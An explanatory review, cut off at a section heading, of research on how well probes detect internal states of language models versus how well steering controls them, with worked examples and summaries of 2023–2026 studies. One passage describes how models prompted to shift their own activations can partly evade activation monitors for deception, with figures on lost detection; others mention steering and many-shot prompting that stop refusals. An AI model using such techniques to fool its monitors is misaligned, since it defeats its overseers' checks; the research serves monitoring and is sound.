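# Detecting and controlling internal states of language models: how far the two abilities come apart, and what this means for monitoring

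## What it means to detect a state and to control it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Before producing each token, it computes vectors of numbers, called activations, at every layer and every token. Researchers with access to a model can record its activations or overwrite them while it runs. Recording may reveal an internal state, such as whether the model can answer a question, even when the text gives no sign of it. Overwriting might change that state and the model's behaviour. In a good number of experiments, a classifier detects a property from the activations almost without error, but edits based on the same classifier barely change what the model writes. Many researchers had expected detection and control to go together. Other studies test whether a model can shift its own activations when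 a prompt tells it to, which matters to anyone who monitors activations for deception.

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked several small models, "What is the capital of Norlandia?" Norlandia does not exist, so a model can say that it knows of no such country or make up a capital. In one of these models, a classifier perfectly distinguished invented things from real ones, but the model still made up answers about most of the invented ones.

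### Reading a state

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that share one running vector per token. This vector is the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token, and every layer adds its output to it:

x(next layer) = x + attention(x and earlier tokens) + MLP(x)

The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token's vector alone. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score for every possible next token. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the stream holds 2,304 numbers per token and passes through 26 layers. This design does not ensure that later layers use everything the stream carries.

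A direction is a vector of length one in this space. Projecting an activation onto it means multiplying their matching entries and summing the products, which gives a single number called the reading. A common way to find a direction is the difference in means. In the Norlandia example, a researcher runs the model on fifty questions about invented things and fifty about real ones, averages the activations within each group, subtracts the real-question average from the invented-question average, and scales the result to length one. A high reading then means that the activation resembles those from the questions about invented things.

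A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each number in the activation. Its weights also define a direction, but this is seldom the same as the difference in means, because many directions can separate the same two groups. A probe used during deployment to flag unwanted states is called an activation monitor.

Probes are usually scored by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC), which is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher reading than a random negative one. For example, ten questions about invented countries and ten about real ones form 100 pairs with one question of each kind. If the question about the invented country gets the higher reading in 95 of those pairs, the AUROC is 0.95. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a score of 1 means every positive case gets a higher reading than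 every negative one.

The AUROC does not show how many true cases an alarm would catch. An alarm needs a threshold, which the operator sets by the number of false alarms that reviewers can handle. Over a million harmless exchanges, a false-positive rate of 5% means 50,000 false alarms, and a rate of 1% means 10,000. Detection at a fixed false-positive rate is the share of true cases that score above the threshold for that rate. This share can be low even when the AUROC is high. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to flag deceptive reports by AI agents, using activations from a second, open model that reread the transcripts. The probe for outright false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set for false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, it caught 18.9% of the deceptive runs. It caught 56.8% at 2% and all of them at 5%. The test held only 37 such runs, so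 these percentages are rough, but detection can vary this much in other tests too, because a few harmless cases with unusually high scores determine a strict threshold while barely affecting the AUROC, which averages over all pairs of true and harmless cases.

### Changing a state from outside

To steer a model, a researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream during a run:

x′ = x + α·d

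Here d is the direction and α is the strength; a negative α pushes the opposite way. External control is the ability to change behaviour with such edits. Unlike reading, steering requires someone to choose the layers, tokens and strength. A weak edit may do nothing, and a very strong one can make the model repeat one word over and over.

Any large enough push will disturb a model, so a change in behaviour proves little by itself. Galeone and colleagues therefore count a direction as causally relevant only if its effect clearly exceeds those of 100 random directions of equal length and ten more built from irrelevant word pairs. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, also check whether pushing along a direction and pushing against it have opposite effects, as they should if the direction governs the behaviour.

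The standard of success matters just as much. In the Norlandia case, it is enough for the model to refuse to name a capital. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) steered models on trivia questions and required the edited answer to be factually right, which is a much higher standard. Adding one vector might stop a model from bluffing, but it is hard to see how it would supply a fact the model lacks.

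### Why people expected one direction to do both jobs

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) divides its programme into reading and control, and treats better reading as a foundation for better control. It reports progress with both on honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) finds that in each of 13 open chat models, one direction largely governs whether the model refuses. That direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 130 papers and describes their common method as identifying how a model represents a concept and then steering that representation.

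The refusal result does not show that the direction that best detects a state will also steer it, because Arditi and colleagues selected their direction for its effect on refusal. They computed candidates at every layer and at several token positions, then chose among them by that effect. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that the two properties are encoded at different tokens, and describes a task in which steering along harmfulness and steering along refusal have opposite effects. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, but steering along them led to much the same trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much.

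Part of the confusion in this field comes from not specifying who detects a state and who controls it. Experiments have assigned these two roles in at least three ways, and results from one arrangement are weak evidence about another.

### A researcher reads and a researcher edits

Suppose the probe flags the Norlandia question, and the researcher pushes the activations further along the "invented" direction. The edit has worked if the model now answers that it knows of no such country and still answers "Paris" when asked about France. It has failed if the model names a capital for Norlandia or, less obviously, if it starts refusing to answer the question about France.

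Roy and colleagues offer two possible explanations for cases where detection succeeds but the edit fails, and their experiments cannot distinguish between them. One is that the probe detects a correlate of the behaviour that does not help to produce it. A probe for invented countries might respond to odd spelling, or to a real distinction between known and unknown names that the later layers do not use to produce the next word. Belinkov (2021) raises this concern in *Probing Classifiers*, noting that high probe accuracy shows what information the activations contain, not whether the model uses it. He describes studies that removed grammatical properties from a model's representations and measured how much its language modelling suffered. The researchers concluded that probes do not always find features the model uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues,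 2025), a review by researchers from many laboratories, also argues that probes detect correlations and that causal claims need causal tests.

The other explanation is that the researcher made the wrong edit. Roy and colleagues changed one layer at one token position with a fixed strength, and a broader or better-placed change might have worked. A failed edit therefore tells us little about whether other edits would work. A successful edit is also limited evidence of how the model normally produces a behaviour, since a strong edit can force that behaviour in a different way.

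This result has no settled name. Galeone and colleagues call it a "detection-intervention gap" and express it as an angle between two directions. Roy and colleagues call it a "detection-correction asymmetry" and measure the share of wrong answers that steering corrects. Walsh and Barkett call it "representation without control". They also distinguish a third property, which is whether a model's behaviour depends on how a question is framed. It may do so whether or not anyone can read the framing from the model's activations or steer with it. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) reports a "detection-steering gap" whose size varies greatly between models, and *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a "decodability-steerability gap". The latter paper also cites a "representation-behavior gap" in software agents that failed to act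 although a probe could read the relevant state almost perfectly. This gap appears without any intervention, as when Gemma invents a capital while the probe flags Norlandia.

"Detection-control gap" can serve as the general term for the difference between how well a specified reader can detect a state and how well a specified controller can change it. A representation-control gap is the narrower case in which the activations represent the property, but changing that representation doesn't change the behaviour.

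### A researcher reads and the model shifts its own activations

In this arrangement, the researcher prompts the model to raise or lower some state and watches the reading of that state, without editing anything inside the model. A resulting shift in the state is called self-modulation. The word "tries" is shorthand for the model's response to the prompt and implies nothing about experience.

A prompt might tell the model to copy a sentence about Norlandia word for word while internally treating Norlandia as a real country. Self-modulation succeeds if the "invented" reading drops to the level usual for France, and fails if the reading doesn't change. The model has to copy the sentence because activations depend on the text. If it were free to change the subject, it would shift the reading through its choice of words, which anyone could see without a probe.

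*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses a design of this kind. The model copies a neutral sentence while the prompt tells it to think, or not to think, about a concept such as bread. The paper describes detection and control as "read" and "write" access to the activations. Several of its measures use the sensitivity index d′, the difference between two mean readings divided by the spread of the baseline. The baseline is the reading when the prompt does not mention the concept. It is needed because a difference between "think about bread" and "do not think about bread" could come entirely from the first instruction, so that difference alone is not evidence that the model can suppress anything. The Norlandia case needs two reference levels because the name itself raises the reading. Comparison with the level under no instruction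 about inner states shows whether the model can lower the reading. Comparison with the level for a real country shows whether it can hide the state.

The effect of a gap between detection and control on a monitor depends on which ability is stronger. The monitor is safe from this kind of evasion if its reading is robust and the model can barely change it, but exposed if the model can change it a lot, however well the monitor scored in ordinary tests. Suppose readings are normally distributed with the same standard deviation whether or not the state is present, and the state raises the average reading by three standard deviations (d′ = 3). The AUROC is then about 0.98, and a threshold with 1% false positives catches 75% of cases. If the model can lower its reading by half a standard deviation, detection falls to 57%. If it can lower its reading by two, detection falls to 9%, although the state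 is still partly detectable, with an AUROC of 0.76. Kowalski and colleagues found that models could evade several kinds of monitor in this way in simple tasks, though imperfectly. AI developers already use probes as safeguards.

### The model reports its state and tries to move it

In the last arrangement, the model also reads its own state. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapts neurofeedback, a technique in which people see a score computed from their brain activity and try to change it. The researchers choose a direction in the model's activations, measure the activations along it for many sentences, and convert each measurement into a label, 0 or 1. The model sees the sentences and their labels in its prompt. In the reporting task, it then has to give the label for a new sentence. In the control tasks, it has to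 produce activations that would earn a stated label, either by writing a new sentence or while processing one that is already fixed.

For Norlandia, the labels would come from the "invented" reading. A model reports correctly if it answers "1" for the new question. It also has control if it can lower the reading when asked for a "0" while the question stays the same. If it can do the first but not the second, detecting a state and controlling it are separate abilities, much as a person can notice a racing pulse without being able to slow it. The reverse is also possible, since a model could shift a reading on request and still mislabel it. Ji-An and colleagues score reports by accuracy, and control by the distance between two sets of readings divided by their average spread. These scores have no common unit, so showing that a model reports better than it controls requires a reference score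 for each ability, such as the best attainable.

A more basic difficulty is that anyone who reads the labelled questions might notice that "1" goes with made-up names and label Norlandia correctly without access to the activations. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) raises this objection to earlier control experiments, arguing that they did not ensure that the model had privileged access to what it was supposed to control, so superficial mechanisms might explain their positive results. A follow-up, *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026), compared how much each model could influence its own readings with how much an outside writer could. When models were free to choose their sentences, none influenced its own readings significantly more than the comparison would predict. When the sentence was fixed, a minority of the models still showed some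 control.

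## Theory: why a direction that detects need not control

A probe's score depends only on the activations, while the effect of changing the activations along the same direction depends on how the later layers process that change. A model with just two numbers in its residual stream is enough to show how much detection and control can differ.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a state s is +1 when a question is about something invented and −1 when it is about something real, and both are equally common. The activation has two coordinates, x and y. Coordinate x equals s plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and y equals 0.2s plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The two noise terms are independent and normally distributed. The later layers use only y. They compute a logit, 2y, which is a score that the model converts into a probability of declining to answer, with higher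 logits making declining more likely.

The average activation is (1, 0.2) for invented things and (−1, −0.2) for real ones, so the difference in means is (2, 0.4). The best linear probe multiplies this difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which records how much the coordinates vary, separately and together, within each state. With independent noise, this amounts to dividing each entry by its variance:

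probe = (2 / 0.1², 0.4 / 1²) = (200, 0.4)

Scaled to length one, the probe is about (1, 0.002). Moving the activation one unit along it raises y by 0.002 and the logit by 2 × 0.002 = 0.004. The difference in means has length √(2² + 0.4²) = 2.04, so its unit vector is (0.98, 0.196). Moving one unit along that vector raises the logit by 2 × 0.196 = 0.39. Moving one unit along y raises it by 2.

We can compare how well the directions detect the state by calculating d′ for each. For the difference in means, the gap between the average readings is 2.04 and the noise is √(0.98² × 0.01 + 0.196² × 1) = 0.22, so d′ is 9.3. When the noise is normal and equally large in both states, the AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Coordinate y has a d′ of 0.4, so its AUROC is Φ(0.4/√2) = Φ(0.28) = 0.61.

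| Direction | Components (x, y) | Gap between average readings | Noise in the reading | d′ | AUROC | Change in logit per unit of push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear probe | (1.00, 0.002) | 2.00 | 0.10 | 20 | about 1 | 0.004 |
| Difference in means | (0.98, 0.196) | 2.04 | 0.22 | 9.3 | about 1 | 0.39 |
| Coordinate y | (0, 1) | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.4 | 0.61 | 2 |

The probe direction and the difference in means are only 11 degrees apart, and both detect the state almost without error. But a push along the difference in means moves the logit about 100 times as far as a push along the probe direction.

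When the state changes from −1 to +1, the logit rises by 0.8 on average. Pushing the activation along the difference in means by 2.04, the distance between the two average activations, has the same effect. A push of two units along the probe direction moves the probe's reading from one state's average to the other's, but raises the logit by only 0.008. Raising the logit by 0.8 this way would take a push of 200 units, about 100 times the distance between the states. In a real model, a push that far outside the normal range would probably ruin the generated text.

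The example is extreme because the later layers do not use x at all. If the logit were x + 2y, a one-unit step along the same probe direction would raise it by about 1, and the probe's AUROC would not change.

### The same split in real models

Researchers usually have fewer labelled examples than the activation has coordinates, so the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. They commonly fix this by adding a constant, λ, to every variance before inverting. In the example, setting λ to the average of the two variances (0.505) gives a probe that moves the logit by 0.14 per unit instead of 0.004 and still detects almost perfectly. As λ grows, the probe's direction approaches the difference in means. Two probes with nearly identical detection scores can therefore differ greatly in how well they steer just because they use different values of λ.

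Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested directions along this whole range for two properties, the truth of an answer and the sentiment of a review, in three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. A stronger push usually increases both the intended effect and the side effects, so they compared directions at an equal side effect, measured as the shift in the model's next-token predictions on unrelated sentences. Detection was best when λ was near the average variance, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. At the difference in means, AUROCs fell to between 0.60 and 0.89, a much larger loss than in the two-dimensional example. Steering worked best closer to the difference in means. The best steering direction was the same as the best detecting direction, or closer to the difference in means, in 59 of 60 cases (ten layers in each of three models,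 for two properties).

For truthfulness, steering along directions near the best probe had 21% to 64% of the effect of steering along the difference in means. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this exception largely to their use of different texts for probing and steering. They measured steering by changes in the relative probability of answers or words, so even a large effect may not have changed what a model wrote.

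Part of the explanation comes from brain imaging. In 2014, Haufe and colleagues distinguished between a filter, which extracts a signal from data, and a pattern, which describes how the signal appears in the data. A filter can give weight to a variable unrelated to the signal if doing so cancels noise. Suppose x = s + n and y = n, where s is the signal and n is random noise. The probe x − y recovers s exactly, although y carries no information about s by itself. Steering along this probe lowers y, but a real change in s would leave y unchanged.

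The pattern is the difference in means. Sadeghi and Becker show that multiplying the ideal probe by the total covariance of the activations, which includes the variation between states, gives the difference in means up to a scale factor. In the main example, the total covariance matrix has rows (1.01, 0.2) and (0.2, 1.04). Multiplying it by the probe (200, 0.4) gives (202.08, 40.416), which is 101.04 times (2, 0.4). This makes the difference in means a reasonable first choice for steering, but it may still fail because the later layers might not use most of that difference either, or because the two sets of examples might differ in ways unrelated to the state.

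### Measuring the angle between two directions

The cosine of the angle between two unit vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. In the example, the cosine with coordinate y is 0.002 for the probe and 0.196 for the difference in means. A unit push along y changes the logit by 2, so multiplying each cosine by 2 gives the logit changes in the table. In a linear system, the effect of a push is therefore the largest effect a push of that length can have, multiplied by the cosine between its direction and the direction that moves the output most.

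In a space with thousands of dimensions, the cosine between unrelated directions is small. The squares of a unit vector's d entries add up to 1, so for a random vector each square averages 1/d. The cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction behaves like one of those entries, so its typical size is 1/√d. In a plane this is 0.71. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B it is 1/48, or about 0.02, and 95% of random pairs have a cosine between about −0.04 and 0.04. Galeone and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.12 for hallucination, which is far above chance. But the squared cosine gives the share of squared length that two vectors have in common, so only about 1.4% of the squared length of a push along one vector lies along the other, and the rest is perpendicular to it.

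A large activation can contain many directions that detect the same state, so there may be no single detecting direction to compare with the controlling one. Suppose 2,304 coordinates all behave like y, each with mean 0.2s and independent noise of standard deviation 1. One such coordinate has a d′ of 0.4 and an AUROC of 0.61. Adding up 100 of them multiplies the gap between the averages by 100 and the noise by only 10, so the sum has a d′ of 4 and an AUROC of 0.998. The 2,304 coordinates contain 23 separate groups of 100, which give 23 detectors that are perpendicular because they share no coordinates. If the output depends on only one group, the other 22 detect the state just as well, but changing them has no effect on behaviour.

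Galeone and colleagues built two detectors for invented things in Gemma, one from activations and the other from the output weights of words such as "Unfortunately" and "The", which tend to open cautious and confident answers. Both had an AUROC of about 1, but the cosine between them was 0.11. Contrary to their hopes, a low cosine between detection and control directions did not identify behaviours that are hard to steer. When they built the two directions independently, the cosine was close to chance even for an output format that they could steer easily. The format differed in that the direction that steered it also detected it, which can be established only by testing the direction in both roles, not by measuring an angle.

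The cosine was more predictive in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments. They assumed that a push affects behaviour only through its component along the difference in means. They then predicted each direction's effect from its cosine with the difference in means and the strongest push that the limit on side effects allowed. For directions near the best probe, the cosine was 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit allowed pushes 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as along the difference in means. Across 14 directions, predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.91 to 1.00 in the six combinations of model and property. The predicted sizes were less reliable. For truthfulness in Gemma 3 12B, the predicted effect near the best probe was 33% of the effect of the difference in means, but the measured effect was 64%.

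These two results are compatible. Sadeghi and Becker started from the measured effect of the difference in means, so they already knew how far the behaviour would respond to steering. They used the cosine to rank other directions for the same behaviour. Galeone and colleagues wanted to use the cosine to identify which behaviours respond to steering, but whether a behaviour responds depends on the later layers.

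### Observability and controllability

Control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines and other changing systems on course, has long distinguished detecting a system's state from controlling it. A system is observable if an observer can work out its internal state from its outputs. It is controllable if suitable inputs can drive it to any state. Neither property implies the other. For example, a sealed tank with a gauge but no valve is observable but not controllable.

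The first applications of control theory to language models considered users who can only read and write text. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) calls a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting text will almost surely lead the model to produce it within a limited number of steps. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) studies which outputs a user can reach with a prompt of at most k tokens. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (2024) studies observability and finds that models are generally observable without a system prompt (the provider's standing instructions) but not with one, because different sequences of internal states can then produce the same text.

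Observability in this sense is trivial for a researcher who can record every activation, but finding a particular property in the record is harder. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) adapts the definitions to this problem for models that take in camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. In the paper, a feature of the robot's behaviour is observable at a layer if a single function recovers its value from that layer's activations for every input. A feature is controllable to a target range if a single rule for editing the layer brings the resulting behaviour into that range for every input. No trained model is likely to meet these standards exactly, so the paper reports how accurately the function recovers the feature and how often the edit works. Both results depend on which functions and edits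 the researcher allows, which here were linear functions and added vectors.

Their definition of control refers to behaviour for a good reason. Adding a multiple of a probe's weights w to an activation h always changes the probe's reading:

w·(h + αw) = w·h + α|w|²

A researcher can therefore set the reading to any value by choosing α, whether or not the later layers use that direction. Buurmeijer and colleagues use this fact to compute the smallest push that brings the reading into the target range, and they say that the guarantee covers only the reading. In the two-dimensional example, their method would bring the reading to any target but barely change the logit. So they also tested the behavior of a robot told to pick up a mug of coffee. It took the mug by the handle in 14% of 50 runs without the edit and in 74% of 50 runs with it.

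Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, used the same kind of push on a version of the same robot model and got no useful control. The property was task progress, the share of a task still to be done. They separate three claims that researchers often run together:

- Weak decodability: a probe works on new examples like those it learned from.
- Strong decodability: the same probe still works after someone changes the inputs on which the property depends.
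- Steerability: setting the reading to the value it would have for a changed input makes the model act as it would on that input.

A probe on the first layer accounted for 95% of the variation in task progress. But its reading hardly changed when the researchers replaced "pear" with "apple" in the instruction and kept the images the same, although the robot was now making no progress on its assigned task. The probe had apparently learned to estimate progress from the images alone. A probe trained on such altered instructions at a later layer did respond to the change, but accounted for only 33% of the variation in ordinary runs.

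To test steering, Bhardwaj and colleagues moved the first-layer reading of progress forward by a fifth of the task. The readings at later layers stayed the same, and the robot's actions came no closer to those recorded at the later point in the demonstration. This is good evidence that this edit had no useful effect, but weaker evidence that the model does not use progress. The test covered only five demonstrations, and the cameras still showed the earlier scene, so a model that combined progress with the camera images might also have failed to shift its actions.

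### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Observability and controllability describe whether a push works, without explaining why it fails. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, break its effect into three quantities. They measure a concept by the total probability of the tokens that express it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. For a small push v, the change in that probability is approximately

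σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv)

Here J is the matrix of derivatives that maps a small change in the activation to the change in each token's logit. The vector r has a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for the others. The standard deviation σ and the correlation are computed over the whole vocabulary, with each token weighted by its current probability.

Capacity, σ(Jv), measures how unevenly a push along the direction v changes the logits. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only uneven changes matter. Capacity is near zero when the push barely changes the output of the later layers.

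Responsiveness, σ(r), depends only on the context. It equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the total probability of the concept's tokens. This is 0.5 when P is 0.5 and about 0.03 when P is 0.001 or 0.999, so a concept that is very unlikely in the context, or already almost certain, is hard to promote.

Alignment, Corr(r, Jv), is the correlation between the concept's tokens, r, and the logit changes caused by a push along v, Jv. If it is negative, the push makes the concept less likely.

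We can calculate all three factors for the two-dimensional example. Suppose the logit 2y belongs to a token that opens a refusal and all other logits stay fixed. Any push that raises y then has an alignment of 1, and the product of the three factors is the change in the logit times P(1 − P). With P at one half, a push of 0.1 raises the probability of a refusal by about 5 percentage points along y, 1 point along the difference in means and 0.01 points along the probe. The push along the probe has so little effect because the probe direction lacks capacity. With P at 0.001, the context limits the effect, and even the push along y adds only 0.02 points.

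Shafran and Geva measured these quantities for 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Capacity was concentrated in an effective number of only 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, or about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. These directions differed from one context to the next. Differences in means had 26% more capacity than linear probes, which had 38% more than random directions. Responsiveness also set a tight limit. As long as the text remained fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens that had already been among the most likely 2.5%.

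Alignment varied so much that a fixed steering direction can hardly suit every context. In most of the models, the best directions for promoting the same concept in two different contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. For example, in the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", a push towards "green" had an alignment of 0.14 at the last token and 0.88 at the earlier word "green". The last token had more than three times the capacity of the earlier word, but the estimated effect of the push was 3.2 times as large at the earlier word.

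In a larger test on 16,000 passages of web text, Shafran and Geva compared cases in the top and bottom quarters of each quantity. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, while low alignment could make steering suppress the concept. These results partly follow from the formula, which multiplies the three factors, so a low value for any one makes the product small. But the formula is exact only for very small pushes, so it was not obvious that steering at useful strengths would follow it, or that each factor would be low on its own in ordinary text.

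They then trained probes that could use only the 128 directions with the highest average capacity, or 3.6% of the 3,584 dimensions in Gemma 2 9B. The steering score combined how strongly the text expressed the concept with how fluent it was. The median gain in this score over ordinary probes was 118% for Gemma, 57% for Qwen, 23% for Mistral and 17% for Llama. Median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. In the two-dimensional example, the same restriction would leave only y and cut the AUROC from about 1 to 0.61. The small loss in real models suggests that the models represent these 50 concepts in many directions, including some that the later layers use, and that ordinary probes often use others. The restricted probes often steered no better than the difference in means, which takes one subtraction to compute.

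In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) keep the ordinary probe but change how they move the activation. Softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, makes some changes to an activation matter far more than others of the same length. They prove that their method, dual steering, changes a target concept while changing other concepts as little as possible. The proof covers only representations that feed directly into a softmax, not edits to earlier layers, where most steering takes place.

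### Steered states that no prompt produces

Even when steering works, it may put a model into a state it could never enter in normal use. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, ask whether any prompt could produce the same activations as a steered run. A function is surjective if it reaches every point of its target space. The function from prompts to activations is not surjective, because activations can lie anywhere in a continuous space, but a model with a finite vocabulary and a limited context has only finitely many possible prompts.

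Steering could still happen to land on a state that some prompt produces, so the paper proves three further results. If a model starts from random weights and the steering vector is random, the probability that the steered state exactly matches one produced by any prompt is zero. The same is true when the vector is a difference in means computed from the model's own activations. And if someone chooses a vector to force a match at one token, the activations differ at the next token with probability one.

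In the proof, the squared distance between a steered activation and the activation from another prompt is a function of the model's weights. This function equals its Taylor series near every point, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that has probability zero. A single choice of weights that gives a nonzero distance rules out the first case. Because there are only countably many prompts, the probability that the steered activation matches the activation from any of them is also zero. An earlier result by Nikolaou and colleagues extends the argument from random weights to trained ones.

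Mishra and colleagues also tested three models with about a billion parameters or fewer, using ten prompts for each of two steering vectors. One test used an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token at each position. It recovered every prompt from normal activations, but always failed at the first token when the activations were steered. The nearest match was usually the original prompt, and running that prompt gave the unsteered answer.

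In another test, the researchers tried to produce the steered behaviour through the prompt, by putting up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before a new harmful request. With 32 or more examples, a Llama model often stopped refusing, as it did under steering. But its activations were further from the steered ones than they were with no examples. Steering and prompting produced similar behaviour through different internal states.

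The theorem is about exact equality, so it would hold even for a push of a billionth of a unit, which would have no visible effect on the output. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a prompt can come to a steered state. Their proof does not cover models that store numbers at reduced precision, although a test on one such model gave similar results. The theorem therefore cannot show that prompts cannot produce a steered behaviour, and prompts did produce one in the refusal test.

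Steering experiments don't show whether a model can control its own activations. When a model responds to an instruction about its activations, it can reach only the states that its normal computation produces from some text. A researcher who steers the model can also produce other states, so successful steering is not evidence that the model could make the same change by itself. Failed steering is not evidence that it couldn't, because an instruction can change many directions at many layers and tokens, while most steering experiments change only one direction. A model also wouldn't have to reproduce a steered state to evade a monitor. Many different activations give a linear monitor the same reading, and the model would need to reach only one of them.

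## Steering experiments on hallucination: near-perfect detection, weak control

Galeone and colleagues tried to stop the chat version of Gemma 2 2B from making up answers by strengthening the signal that a name is invented. Roy and colleagues tried a similar edit on seven models that had answered trivia questions wrongly. Both teams report that detection worked better than control. Other researchers got better results with the same model, or the same set of trivia questions, by editing other layers or by trying to make the model refuse to answer rather than answer correctly.

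### Telling invented things from real ones

Galeone and colleagues wrote 50 questions about invented things, such as "Pyrithanium" and the "Zumareth Protocol", and 50 matching questions about real ones. Gemma makes up answers to about 70% of questions about invented things. The researchers tried six ways of distinguishing the two groups of questions using the model's internal states.

| Detector | Where it reads | Result |
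|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Every layer | AUROC 1.000 from layer 5 on |
| One attention head | Layer 9 | AUROC 1.000 |
| Uncertainty among the top five next tokens | Layer 25 | AUROC 0.913 |
| One MLP neuron | Layer 15 | 88% accuracy |
| One sparse-autoencoder feature | Layer 22 | Active for 88% of invented things and no real ones |
| Length of the name's input vector | Before the first layer | 83% accuracy |

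The third detector uses the logit lens, which converts an intermediate activation into next-token probabilities as if it came from the last layer. The fifth uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are called features, and the detector uses one that responds mainly to unfamiliar names.

A linear probe with 2,304 weights can separate 100 examples perfectly even if their labels are random, so a perfect score on the training data would not show that the two groups differ. Galeone and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the probe on each question after training it on all the others. The groups do differ, then, but it is less clear how. The length of a name's input vector, which the model looks up before it computes anything, already gives 83% accuracy, so unusual spelling probably explains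 much of the separation. The researchers reply that the attention head also separates obscure real things from common ones, with an AUROC of 0.993. But obscure names are rare in training text too, so the head may respond to how familiar a name is rather than to whether the model can answer the question.

The probe and the steering experiments also have different targets, since the probe separates invented things from real ones and the steering is meant to turn made-up answers into refusals. Gemma already refuses some questions about invented things, and a probe could score perfectly without showing which questions those are.

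### Two directions made from lists of words

A model's output matrix has one row of weights for each token. A token's logit is the dot product of its row and the final activation, so adding that row to the activation makes the token more likely. Galeone and colleagues built each direction by averaging the rows for one set of tokens and subtracting the average of the rows for another set.

| Direction | Tokens added | Tokens subtracted |
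|---|---|---|
| Detecting | I, Unfortunately, There, It, This | The, In, Paris, Tokyo, 1 |
| Refusing | No, cannot, doesn't, I | The, Yes, is, It |

The researchers chose "The" and "In" because these are the most common first words of Gemma's made-up answers. They also tested the difference in means, which doesn't require choosing words.

The refusing direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the detecting direction and −0.06 with the difference in means. The cosine between the refusing and detecting directions stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B). Galeone and colleagues suggest that this small positive value reflects a regularity in how language models learn to predict text.

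The word lists offer a simpler explanation. Both directions add "I" and subtract "The", while "It" counts towards one and against the other. Each shared token contributes 1/5 × 1/4 = 0.05 to the product of the two directions, so two positive contributions and one negative leave 0.05. If all the rows were perpendicular and equally long, the cosine would be

0.05 / (√(10/25) × √(8/16)) = 0.11

Real rows are neither exactly perpendicular nor equally long, so this does not prove that the overlap produced the result. But the researchers used the same lists in every model, so a similar cosine in all four is weak evidence of anything deeper. Their finding that the cosine in Gemma was 0.1197 before instruction tuning and 0.1200 afterwards is also weak evidence, because the cosine depends only on the output matrix, which the tuning evidently left almost unchanged.

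Instruction tuning did reverse the readings along the detecting direction. Before tuning, real things scored higher than invented ones by 23.2 on average, and afterwards invented things scored higher by 49.8.

### What happened when they pushed

Galeone and colleagues steered Gemma by adding directions to the last six of its 26 layers (20 to 25). They used a strength of 15 for the detecting direction, about a fifth of the usual length of an activation in those layers. The share of made-up answers to 100 questions about invented things fell from about 70% to about 40%, and Gemma wrongly refused none of 50 questions about real things.

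The difference in means had the opposite effect and reduced refusals, though the paper gives no figure for the reduction. Multiplying the sparse-autoencoder feature by up to 50 did not change refusals and led to two fewer correct answers about real things. Switching off the 500 neurons in layer 15 that best separated the two groups did not change behaviour.

A fall of 30 percentage points is a substantial effect, though far from full control, so "failed control" is too strong a description of these results. Steering along the difference in means also affected behaviour, but in the unwanted direction. Steering the opposite way might have increased refusals, but the paper reports no such test. It also doesn't give refusal rates for random directions on these questions, although its method calls for that comparison.

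### Output format: one direction that does both jobs

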